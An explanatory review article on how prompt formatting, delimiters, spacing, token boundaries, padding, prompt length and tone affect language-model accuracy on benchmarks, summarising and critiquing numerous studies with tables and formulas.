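A stray quotation mark may do little harm. In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) put school maths problems into eight templates that differed only in stray characters at the start, including a quotation mark in two of them. They tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in a row of blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. When it filled one blank at a time, accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 78.2% across the templates, with 77.1% and 77.6% for the two that had a quotation mark. When it filled four at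 a time, the spread grew from 1.1 points to 3.8. The model then fills each of the four blanks without using what it puts in the other three, so the results can conflict, and this seems to make it more sensitive to small changes.

None of these experiments tested the effect of adding or removing only the quotation marks in prompts to a current chat model. It makes sense to use quotation marks wherever they make a request's meaning clear, but there is no good evidence that they improve answers otherwise.

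### Equivalent layouts with different scores

Researchers have studied the layout of templates much more closely. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats for the same task. Each field in a format has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, joins the fields. If the task has a list of options, the grammar can also label them with letters, digits or Roman numerals in round or square brackets.

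Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules produce them and their descriptors are the same words. For example, "Passage:" can become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". The researchers took the separators and spacings from prompts that people had written and ruled out some unnatural combinations, so the formats are ones that someone might plausibly choose without trying to cause errors.

#### Finding the best and worst formats cheaply

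Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 replies for a single task. Sclar and colleagues needed fewer replies because they treated the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and testing it on a small batch of questions is one pull of the lever.

Suppose a format has been right on *S* of the *N* questions tried so far. The method describes its likely accuracy with a probability distribution,

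$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S)$$

where α and β reflect what the researchers expected before the test. In each round, the program draws one random accuracy from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch. This is called Thompson sampling. With α and β both set to 1, a format that got 14 of 20 questions right has a distribution centred near 68%, and one that got 6 right has a distribution centred near 32%. The second format will rarely produce the highest draw, so the program wastes few further questions on it. A format with few results has a wide distribution and still gets a chance.

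The program uses half of its allowed replies to look for the best format in this way and the other half to look for the worst, by testing the format with the lowest draw. With a limit of 51,200 replies, it estimated the spread to within 1 point of the true value, while dividing the questions equally between formats came within 4 points. A search over 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than ten dollars per task on average.

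#### The 76-point result

In the study, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points on one task, but the median spread across 53 classification tasks and several models was only 7.5 points when the researchers sampled ten formats per task. Over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B, run at reduced numerical precision with one solved example, had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88, also over 320 formats. Testing more formats can widen a spread but never narrow it, so these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested.

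Some of the extreme cases came from tiny edits. In a task that asked which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would get 25% if the four kinds were equally common, so the colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. The 4% score is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability to do the task.

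Most single changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by less than 5 points in tests by Sclar and colleagues. The share that moved it by 5 points or more was 11% when they compared the probabilities of the answer options and 24% when they required the reply to begin with the exact answer, so part of the effect depends on the scoring method.

The direction of an effect is hard to predict. Writing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lowercase raised accuracy on one task from 61% to 71%, but capitalizing "Passage" and "Answer" raised accuracy on another from 37% to 44%. Across two edits in a row, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, which is what random ordering would produce. Improving a format one small step at a time is therefore unlikely to lead to the best one.

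A format that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

#### A single space

An invisible change to a prompt, such as an extra space at the end, can alter individual answers while hardly affecting overall accuracy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and judging grammar. Adding a space at the start of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, as did adding one at the end. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% and 78.4%, respectively.

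A drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 22 correct answers, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some may have been chance variation, which occurs even at temperature 0, the setting used here. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Llama 2 because its software removes such spaces before the model sees them.

### Thirty ways to separate examples

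Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the delimiter between the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried a line break and 29 symbols, such as commas, hashes and question marks, but not the double quotation mark. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that the instruction-tuned version of each model answered correctly.

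| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.68 (&) | 51.99 (line break) | 39.83 | 3.73 | 18.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.53 (#) | 65.02 (!) | 49.73 | 5.72 | 23.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.79 (?) | 60.16 (!) | 43.36 | 5.97 | 29.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.18 (closing bracket) | 80.23 (!) | 73.66 | 4.08 | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 32.97 (?) | 78.59 (@) | 69.30 | 8.80 | 45.62 |

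These are the summary figures from Su and colleagues. Their full results include a lower score for Qwen, 40.05 with the dollar sign, which would make its spread 25 points.

The larger Llama model was not reliably less sensitive to the delimiter than the smaller one. Its spread was slightly lower on MMLU, but on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was 40 points compared with 29. The delimiter mattered much less on ARC-Challenge, where the spreads were 1.8 points for Qwen, 2.6 for the larger Llama, 5.8 for the smaller one and 10.5 for Gemma.

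#### How much one bad delimiter matters

GPT-4o's spread of almost 46 points makes it look like the most sensitive model, but most of that comes from the question mark. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so for 30 scores with a standard deviation of 8.80, the squared distances add up to

$$30 \times 8.80^2 \approx 2{,}323$$

The question mark alone contributes

$$(69.30 - 32.97)^2 \approx 1{,}320$$

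which is 57% of the total. The colon, with a score of 48.89, contributes another 18%. The other 28 delimiters scored between 61.0 and 78.6, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Someone who swapped one of these for another would typically see a change of a few points, and the spread greatly overstates that.

Single delimiters also account for most of the spread in some of the other results. Excluding the question mark reduces Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA from 16.4 points to 2.4, and excluding the line break, which did unusually well, reduces its spread on ARC-Challenge from 10.5 to 2.6. But no single delimiter accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in Qwen's MMLU scores, so there the choice matters across the whole set of delimiters.

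The question mark was the worst delimiter in 6 of the 13 pairings of model and benchmark, which is too often to be a coincidence. One possible reason is that it slightly changes the prompt's meaning. Placed straight after a solved example, it turns "Answer:B" into "Answer:B?", as if the answer were in doubt, and a careful reader might hesitate too. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the poor results of the ampersand or the hash.

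#### Rankings

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, when the three small models share a delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma leads with the other five. A tester who chose the hash would find Gemma almost 8 points better than Qwen, while one who chose the comma would find it more than 9 points worse. Llama comes first only if its rivals use different delimiters from its own. The results therefore support a weaker claim than Su and colleagues make when they say that changing the delimiter is enough to put any model in the lead.

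#### How the answers were scored

The figures for GPT-4o are not directly comparable with the rest. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. OpenAI's interface did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply and used a search pattern to find the answer letter in it. The standard pattern misread the replies, so they wrote their own, which looks for a letter at the start of the reply or after a phrase like "the correct answer is". A right answer in some other form would count as wrong, so the question mark may have changed how GPT-4o phrased its replies more than its ability to answer correctly.

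The open models were also tested under poor conditions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40% on a test where guessing gets 25%. The researchers used a deliberately simple set-up that did not aim for the best scores, and they removed the usual space between "Answer:" and the answer. These choices applied to every delimiter, so they can't explain the differences by themselves, but a model that performs poorly with an unusual template may be more sensitive to the delimiter. A smaller Llama model that Su and colleagues had trained further on ordinary instructions scored between 57.0% and 58.1% with all 30 delimiters, so large spreads are not inevitable.

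All the models in the table date from 2024. The closest evidence for newer models is Romanou and colleagues' finding that changes such as typos and stray spaces could lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by several points.

#### Naming the delimiter

Su and colleagues also told the model what the delimiter was, by adding a line saying that the following were multiple-choice questions with answers, separated by that character. Averaged over all the delimiters, this raised MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points for Qwen and 2.9 points for each of the two Llama models. On ARC-Challenge the gains were between 1.5 and 5 points. On CommonsenseQA they were 1.5 points for Qwen, 25.6 for the larger Llama and 27.9 for the smaller one.

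The MMLU gains are the best evidence that naming the delimiter helps, because on MMLU the new line replaced an existing task description. On the other two tests, the new line seems to have been the only task description, so some of the benefit may have come from telling the model what kind of questions to expect.

Raising a model's average score does not always make it less sensitive to the choice of delimiter. Naming the delimiter cut Qwen's spread on MMLU from 25 points to 16, and the larger Llama's spread on CommonsenseQA from 40 to 18. But the smaller Llama's spread on CommonsenseQA rose from 29 points to 46, because its scores improved far more with some delimiters than with others.

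For people who don't want to add such a line, Su and colleagues recommend a line break or an exclamation mark as the delimiter. This advice works for the open models but not for GPT-4o, which scored below its average with both the line break (67.1%) and the exclamation mark (61.0%), its third-worst delimiter.

### Why such small marks can matter

Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt's format changes the model's internal state in a consistent way, even though its effect on accuracy is hard to predict. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-7B just before it wrote its first token, and trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed. The spread in accuracy between formats also tended to be larger on tasks where the formats were easier to tell apart from a two-number summary of the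 activations (a correlation of 0.42).

#### Attention to the right example

In a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. A delimiter might help by making the relevant example easier to find. Su and colleagues tested this with a lookup task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must give the value for one key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the delimiter.

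The researchers then compared line breaks and spaces as delimiters. They scored how much the correct key influenced the output relative to the other keys, and this score was 25% higher with line breaks. They concluded that a good delimiter steers attention towards the relevant key.

This is plausible but not conclusive. Although the measure is called an attention score, it is based on how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. If a model fails at the task, the correct key will have less influence on its output, whatever caused the failure. To show that attention is the cause, researchers would need to correct it directly while keeping the spaces, and see whether accuracy recovered.

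Models may also handle familiar delimiters better. Line breaks made up 67% of the delimiters that Su and colleagues counted in one public collection of instruction-tuning data, so models trained on such data may recognise them more easily as boundaries. But the exclamation mark also did well with the open models, and it isn't commonly used to separate examples.

#### Punctuation as a store of context

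Punctuation tokens also seem to hold information about the text before them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, took the activations of a single token and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct all the preceding text from them. They scored each token *i* by

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is a summary of the token's activations and *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub> are the tokens before it. A low score means that the earlier text is easy to recover. Punctuation marks and words such as "the" had the lowest scores in every model they examined, while nouns had some of the highest.

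A model could plausibly store a summary of a sentence at its full stop. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so by the time the model reaches the full stop, it has the whole sentence available. A full stop also has little meaning of its own, which might leave more room for a summary than in a noun, which has to represent the thing it refers to.

If models rely on these summaries, removing punctuation should lower accuracy, especially on long texts. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted all punctuation from MMLU and BABILong, a test that hides a few important facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

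| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: no punctuation | BABILong: original | BABILong: no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 33.3 |

Accuracy fell by about 1 point on MMLU and by 3 to 5 points on BABILong, as the idea predicts. A simpler explanation is that text without punctuation is harder to read. People would also make more mistakes with 4,000 tokens of unbroken words. The researchers tried to rule this out by having GPT-4o delete only the punctuation and common words that it classed as safe to remove. Accuracy still fell, by 2 to 3 points on MMLU and 3 to 6 on BABILong. This is better evidence, but it depends on GPT-4o's classifications. It also mixes the effect of removing punctuation with that of removing words such as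 "the", which did more damage on MMLU.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the model's activations and left the text unchanged. They first trained three models to answer short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set the activations of the full stops and question marks to zero. If accuracy collapsed, those tokens were necessary at that layer. In the reverse test, they set the activations of all other tokens to zero. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation was sufficient, meaning it held all the information the model still needed.

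Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but in only 1 of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in none of the layers of a Gemma model. Even the GPT-2 result may be partly an artefact. The example problem ends with a question mark, and a model like GPT-2 works out its answer at the last token, so much of the information has to be there by the later layers, whatever that token is.

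In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the activations of the first full stop with those from a different prompt, then asked about the sentence in that other prompt. If a full stop stores a summary of its sentence, the model should answer as though it had read the other sentence. In the DeepSeek model, the share of such answers jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap hardly affected Gemma's answers.

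So some models store what a sentence said at its full stop, but others store it elsewhere or in several places. This could be one reason the same edit to a template affects models so differently. None of these studies tested that link, for instance by checking whether models that store more in punctuation also have larger spreads.

#### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

The best-understood mechanism concerns the end of the prompt. A tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of the following word, so " processing", with its leading space, is a single token. If a prompt stops at "natural language processin", the tokenizer has to split the last word into " process" and "in". The obvious next letter is "g", but the complete word was always a single token in training, so "g" never followed those two pieces. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that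 a small Llama model gave "g" a probability of just 0.2%.

They call this the partial-token problem. It can arise whenever splitting the prompt and its continuation separately gives different tokens from splitting them together:

$$\text{tokens}(\text{prompt}) + \text{tokens}(\text{continuation}) \neq \text{tokens}(\text{prompt} + \text{continuation})$$

A space at the end of a prompt has the same effect. The model normally generates a word together with the space before it, so when the space is already there, something other than an ordinary word is more likely to come next. This is why developers often advise against ending a prompt with a space.

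Few people stop typing in the middle of an English word, so Xu and colleagues looked for cases where a natural stopping point falls inside a token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. German joins words into compounds, so a prompt can end after "Ei" (egg) when the full word is "Eigelb" (egg yolk). In code, tokenizers often merge several punctuation marks into one token, and with most of the tokenizers tested, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token.

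The researchers then asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the start of the repetition, cut off at one of these points. This should be trivial, but Qwen3 32B continued correctly only 15% of the time in Chinese, 16% in German and 5% in code. When they moved the cutoff back to the nearest token boundary, it was right 94%, 89% and 88% of the time.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models learn more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text, and so assign less probability to the obvious continuation of a split token.

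Software can fix the problem without changing the model. One method, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and makes the model start its continuation with the deleted characters. This brought Qwen3's accuracy to 99% in Chinese, 83% in German and 94% in code. A more thorough method, ByteSampler, considers every sequence of tokens that could have produced the characters in the prompt. It reached 100% in all three and needed about one extra run of the model per prompt on average.

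The partial-token problem rarely affects chat users, because the software inserts a special marker between the prompt and the reply, so the model never has to finish the user's last token. The problem therefore can't explain why an extra space changed GPT-3.5's answers in Salinas and Morstatter's experiment. It matters more for code completion and for tests in which a model continues a text directly. For example, a template that ends with "Answer:" and a space could make a base model look worse than it is.

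## Do longer prompts make answers better or worse?

Longer prompts can make answers better or worse, depending on what the extra text is. "Prompt length" can refer to at least four things. The table shows each as an addition to the question "How long does it take to drive 240 miles at 60 miles an hour?"

| Kind of length | What someone might add | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful instruction | "Give the time in hours." | 4 hours |
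| Irrelevant padding | A page from a novel, before the question | 4 hours |
| Longer problem | A 20-minute stop after every 100 miles | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| More examples | Two solved driving problems, before the question | 4 hours |

Unlike the other additions, making the problem longer changes the request, so a lower score on the longer problem isn't evidence of prompt sensitivity.

A raw correlation between word count and accuracy mixes the effects of instructions, padding and problem difficulty. If instructions raised accuracy and padding lowered it by the same amount, a collection of prompts with both might show no correlation. Hard problems often take more words to state, so a correlation can also appear when length itself has no effect on the model.

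### Why longer maths problems have more failures

Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave 607 new competition-style maths problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b). Every model had five tries at each problem. This gave 3,035 failure rates, one for each pairing of model and problem. The researchers then fitted a line for each model, and the average line was

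$$\text{failure rate} = \beta_0 + 0.118 \times \log(1 + \text{number of words})$$

If the logarithm is natural, the failure rate rises by 0.118 × ln 2, or about 8 percentage points, when the number of words doubles. With base-10 logarithms, the rise would be under 4 points.

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but its other estimates fit natural logarithms. They match the actual differences between the five models when the logarithm is about 4.5. That is a realistic problem length of about 90 words with natural logarithms, but about 30,000 words in base 10. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling the length is about 3 to 13 points.

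Problem difficulty alone could produce this result. The length of a problem's written solution correlated with failure slightly more strongly than the length of the problem itself (rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.28). The models never saw the solutions, so long solutions can't have confused them. Long solutions must instead be a sign of harder problems, and long problem statements may be too.

The way the researchers collected the problems may have strengthened the link. They rejected or sent back for revision problems that strong models could solve, and a writer who makes a problem harder by adding conditions also makes it longer. Cabrera and colleagues call the link descriptive, not causal.

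### What irrelevant padding does

A padding experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the task fixed and adding only text the model doesn't need. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) padded the same reasoning questions, varying the padding's length, type and position. Accuracy fell noticeably at input lengths far below the models' maximum.

Padding a prompt can make a model's answers worse even when the model can find the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting essays between the information a model needed and the question about it. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite both word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

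Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, which should distract a model less. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and 1 point on MMLU. Gemini gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost 4 on MMLU. Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on GSM8K, and its MMLU score fell 68 points to about 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

A score that low suggests Claude often gave no usable answer, perhaps because the prompt seemed broken. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates that *x*<sub>2</sub> equals 100, then writes three steps later that it doesn't have the value. The padding also split each problem in two, which few real prompts do.

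#### Is length itself to blame?

In another experiment, Du and colleagues masked the padding so the model could not attend to it, but kept the position numbers of the remaining tokens unchanged. Accuracy fell again, so they concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this. Liu put a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler text and asked five small models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, such as random words, Qwen2.5 1.5B still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. Hiding the same filler from the model lowered its accuracy to about 50%. Liu attributes this drop to the large gap that hidden filler leaves in the token numbering, which the model never encountered in training. If so, the earlier experiment measured the combined effect of length and the gap.

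Adding blank space may also be a poor way to test the effect of prompt length. On MMLU, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% without padding and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary filler, but only 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

Liu argues that the real problem is text that competes with the relevant statement for the model's attention. The share of attention that the statement gets is

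$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s*\* is the statement's attention score and the *s<sub>j</sub>* are the scores of everything else. Suppose the statement scores 8 and each of 30,000 filler tokens scores −4. The statement then keeps 84% of the attention. Adding a single rival that also scores 8 cuts its share to 46%.

When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same form as the relevant one, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and above fell to between 11% and 21%. This was partly because the prompts also contained statements that gave the river a different code, so a careful reader couldn't tell which code was correct. Adding up to five statements in the same form about other things made almost no difference to accuracy.

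Liu's results therefore show that a small model can find a fact in a lot of harmless text, but not that padding is harmless when the model has to reason.

#### Padding and newer reasoning models

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 that reason at length before answering. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each problem, with labels marking the plays as old data. In another condition, they left out the plays and put two unrelated problems in one prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on 400 olympiad maths problems and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The last column shows how much the plays changed reasoning length on the maths problems.

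| Model | Maths: alone | Maths: after plays | Maths: two at once | GPQA: alone | GPQA: after plays | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 62.4 | 85.1 | 82.1 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 52.8 | 84.1 | 82.6 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | −14% |
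| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 81.6 | 78.0 | −21% |

The plays lowered accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 21 points. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since the tests have only a few hundred questions. In repeated runs on 30 of the maths problems, the plays lowered accuracy mostly on the medium and hard ones.

When the researchers padded the prompts with proofs of olympiad lemmas instead of Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5 68.0%, almost the same as before.

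#### Why the reasoning gets shorter

The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning that the researchers read, Qwen3 32B mentioned them only briefly and dismissed them as irrelevant. It took nearly as many tokens to reach its first possible answer with the plays (698) as without them (797), but its checking afterwards shrank from about 2,600 tokens to 1,700.

To test whether the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from there. Without padding, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of padding, it did so 46% of the time and wrote "wait" about half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the padding must have caused the difference.

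Less checking probably explains only part of the drop in scores. The researchers trained a small Olmo model on padded examples until padding hardly changed the length of its reasoning. Padding still lowered its accuracy on a maths test by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points before the extra training. When the researchers told Gemma 4 to check everything again, it also gained more if they removed the plays first (71.8%, compared with 68.3% with the plays still there).

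### More work in one prompt

Putting two problems in one prompt lowered maths accuracy by 10 to 20 points, even though the second problem added far less text than the plays did. This was a larger drop than the plays caused for four of the five models, and the same drop for gpt-oss-120b. Results on GPQA were mixed.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) separates the amount of work from the amount of text more directly. Models do worse when they have to process many items in one prompt. The researchers padded every item with sentences like "The sky is blue", which more than doubled the average prompt length. With the number of items fixed, success rates stayed broadly similar, so length alone is unlikely to explain the decline. However, the padding was repetitive and easy to ignore, and more realistic filler might lower success rates more.

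### When extra text helps

An extra instruction can help a lot if it tells the model something it needs, as naming the delimiter did in Su and colleagues' tests. But longer instructions are not generally better. Rodionov and colleagues replaced their one-line instruction with about 70 words telling the models to make the maximum effort and check every assumption. Without padding, this changed the maths scores of three models by −0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 points. The models already reasoned at length, so they were mostly doing what the new instruction required. When the plays came first as padding, the longer instruction raised the scores of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 by 3 to 4 points but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.

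Repeating a prompt can also improve answers, even though it adds length without adding information. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared prompts given once with the same prompts given twice, using models that answered without reasoning first. The repeated prompts did better in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and worse in none. On one task designed for the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21% to 97%.

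Repeating the prompt may work because the model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model first processes them without the question as context. In the second copy, it can use the question from the first copy when it processes the options again.

If this explanation is right, repetition should help less when the model can restate the question while working towards an answer. Results in *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) fit this prediction. Repeating the question raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B by an average of 3.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but only 0.7 points with the default prompt.

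### Shortening a prompt

Prompt compression means shortening a prompt while trying to keep everything the model needs. In a simple version, Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant parts of a long prompt, then gave it a new prompt containing only those parts and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a test of long inputs. The method depends on the model picking out the right parts, which was easy in their padding experiments because the needed information was in one block at the start.

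Dropping small words and punctuation from a prompt, as in a telegram, removes text that a reader can do without but that a model may still use. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the accuracy of several small models by a few points, even when GPT-4o chose what was safe to remove. So removing a page of irrelevant text is a much better way to shorten a prompt than dropping words like "the".

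Among short prompts, length seems to have little effect on how well a reply reads. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 403 prompts of 3 to 47 tokens into four groups by length. A tiny model wrote the first eight words of each reply, and a large one continued. A judge model then scored the replies for qualities such as fluency and coherence. The average scores were 4.58, 4.52, 4.69 and 4.64 out of 5, from the shortest prompts to the longest. Because of what the judge scored, these results are weak evidence about accuracy. The groups also contained different questions, which could hide a small effect of length.

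### How prompt length affects reply length

A longer prompt can lead to a shorter reply. Developers often put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B answer each of 500 programming requests eight times with a fixed system prompt and eight times without. The system prompt typically made the replies shorter and often made their length vary less from one attempt to the next.

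This result comes from one system prompt, and a different one that asked for detailed explanations could have the opposite effect. Shorter replies also have less room to vary in length. If every reply became half as long, the differences in length would halve too, but length would be no easier to predict in percentage terms.

Padding can also shorten replies even when the model doesn't reason first. In Rodionov and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode off wrote an average of 1,664 tokens per maths problem without padding, and 1,348 when the plays came before the problem.

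Detecting such effects requires repeated samples, because reply length varies a lot even when the prompt stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a reply typically differed from the median length for its prompt by 11% to 18%, depending on the model and task. In six examples they highlight from prompts sampled 100 times, the longest reply was two to four times the median length.

### Which model is best for long prompts?

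If length affects some models more than others, the best model for short prompts might not be the best for long ones. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for this in data from Arena, where people see two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. They gave each model *i* a quality score that changes in a straight line with the prompt's length *x* in tokens:

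$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + \beta_i x$$

The probability that people prefer model *j* to model *i* is then

$$\frac{e^{\theta_j(x)}}{e^{\theta_j(x)} + e^{\theta_i(x)}}$$

For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, one version of GPT-4 clearly ranked first, an older version second and the small model Vicuna 7B last, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 in between. The ranking became less certain as prompts got longer. From 1,127 tokens on, the data were consistent with any of the five models holding any position.

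This doesn't mean that the models are equally good at long prompts. If the data contain few long prompts, there is little to rank the models by. The straight-line assumption also makes the uncertainty grow with length. If two models differ by *a* in their starting scores and by *b* in their slopes, the variance of the estimated gap between them is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat a) + 2x\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, \hat b) + x^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat b)$$

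For long prompts, the last term dominates, so a small uncertainty about the slopes becomes a large uncertainty about the ranking.

Only the slopes in this analysis could show whether prompt length affects the ranking, and no two models had significantly different slopes. The study therefore gives no firm evidence that prompt length changes which model people prefer. All five models date from 2023. The researchers also ranked newer models, such as Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but by type of task, not length.

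### What to expect from each kind of length

An instruction is worth adding when it supplies something the model would otherwise have to guess, such as the required format or what a symbol means. Telling a reasoning model to think hard seems to add little.

Irrelevant padding is worth removing, especially before hard problems. Its effect on recent reasoning models ranges from zero to about 20 points. A model that correctly identifies the padding as irrelevant may still check its work less. Simple lookups in harmless text seem much less affected.

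When a model scores lower on a longer problem, the most likely reason is that the problem is harder or involves more work. Someone with several unrelated problems will probably get better answers by sending them separately.

The effect of adding solved examples is harder to predict from these experiments, since none of them varied the number. Examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they also lengthen the prompt. Liu's results suggest that a few extra statements in the same form as the relevant one do little harm if they don't contradict it, although that was a lookup task with small models. Anyone comparing two examples with ten should keep the template the same and try more than one delimiter, since ten examples contain more delimiters than two.

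## Do polite, casual or non-standard prompts get less accurate answers?

Most models answer about equally well whether or not the user is polite, although extreme flattery and threats have lowered some models' scores by around 10 points. Casual speech, typos and second-language English can also lower accuracy. It is unclear how much of that loss comes from the style itself, because rewriting a question in another style often removes or blurs information needed to answer it.

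### Does rudeness help?

In one small experiment, GPT-4o answered more accurately when the prompt was rude. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on maths, science and history, then made five versions of each by adding openings that ranged from very polite (e.g. "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to very rude (e.g. "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). GPT-4o answered every version ten times, and its accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones.

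On a 50-question test, 4 points is two questions. The researchers reported that the difference was highly significant, but they calculated this from ten total scores for each tone, all on the same 50 questions. This shows that GPT-4o would probably do better again with very rude prompts on these questions. It is weak evidence about whether rudeness helps with other questions, because the test sampled only 50. If the very rude prompts gained two correct answers and lost none, a question-by-question test would give a p-value of 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses match.

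Every prompt included the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question", even those that went on to insult the model, so none was purely rude.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o the same 50 questions again, and its accuracy no longer rose steadily. The table shows the averages in percent.

| Tone | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
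| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

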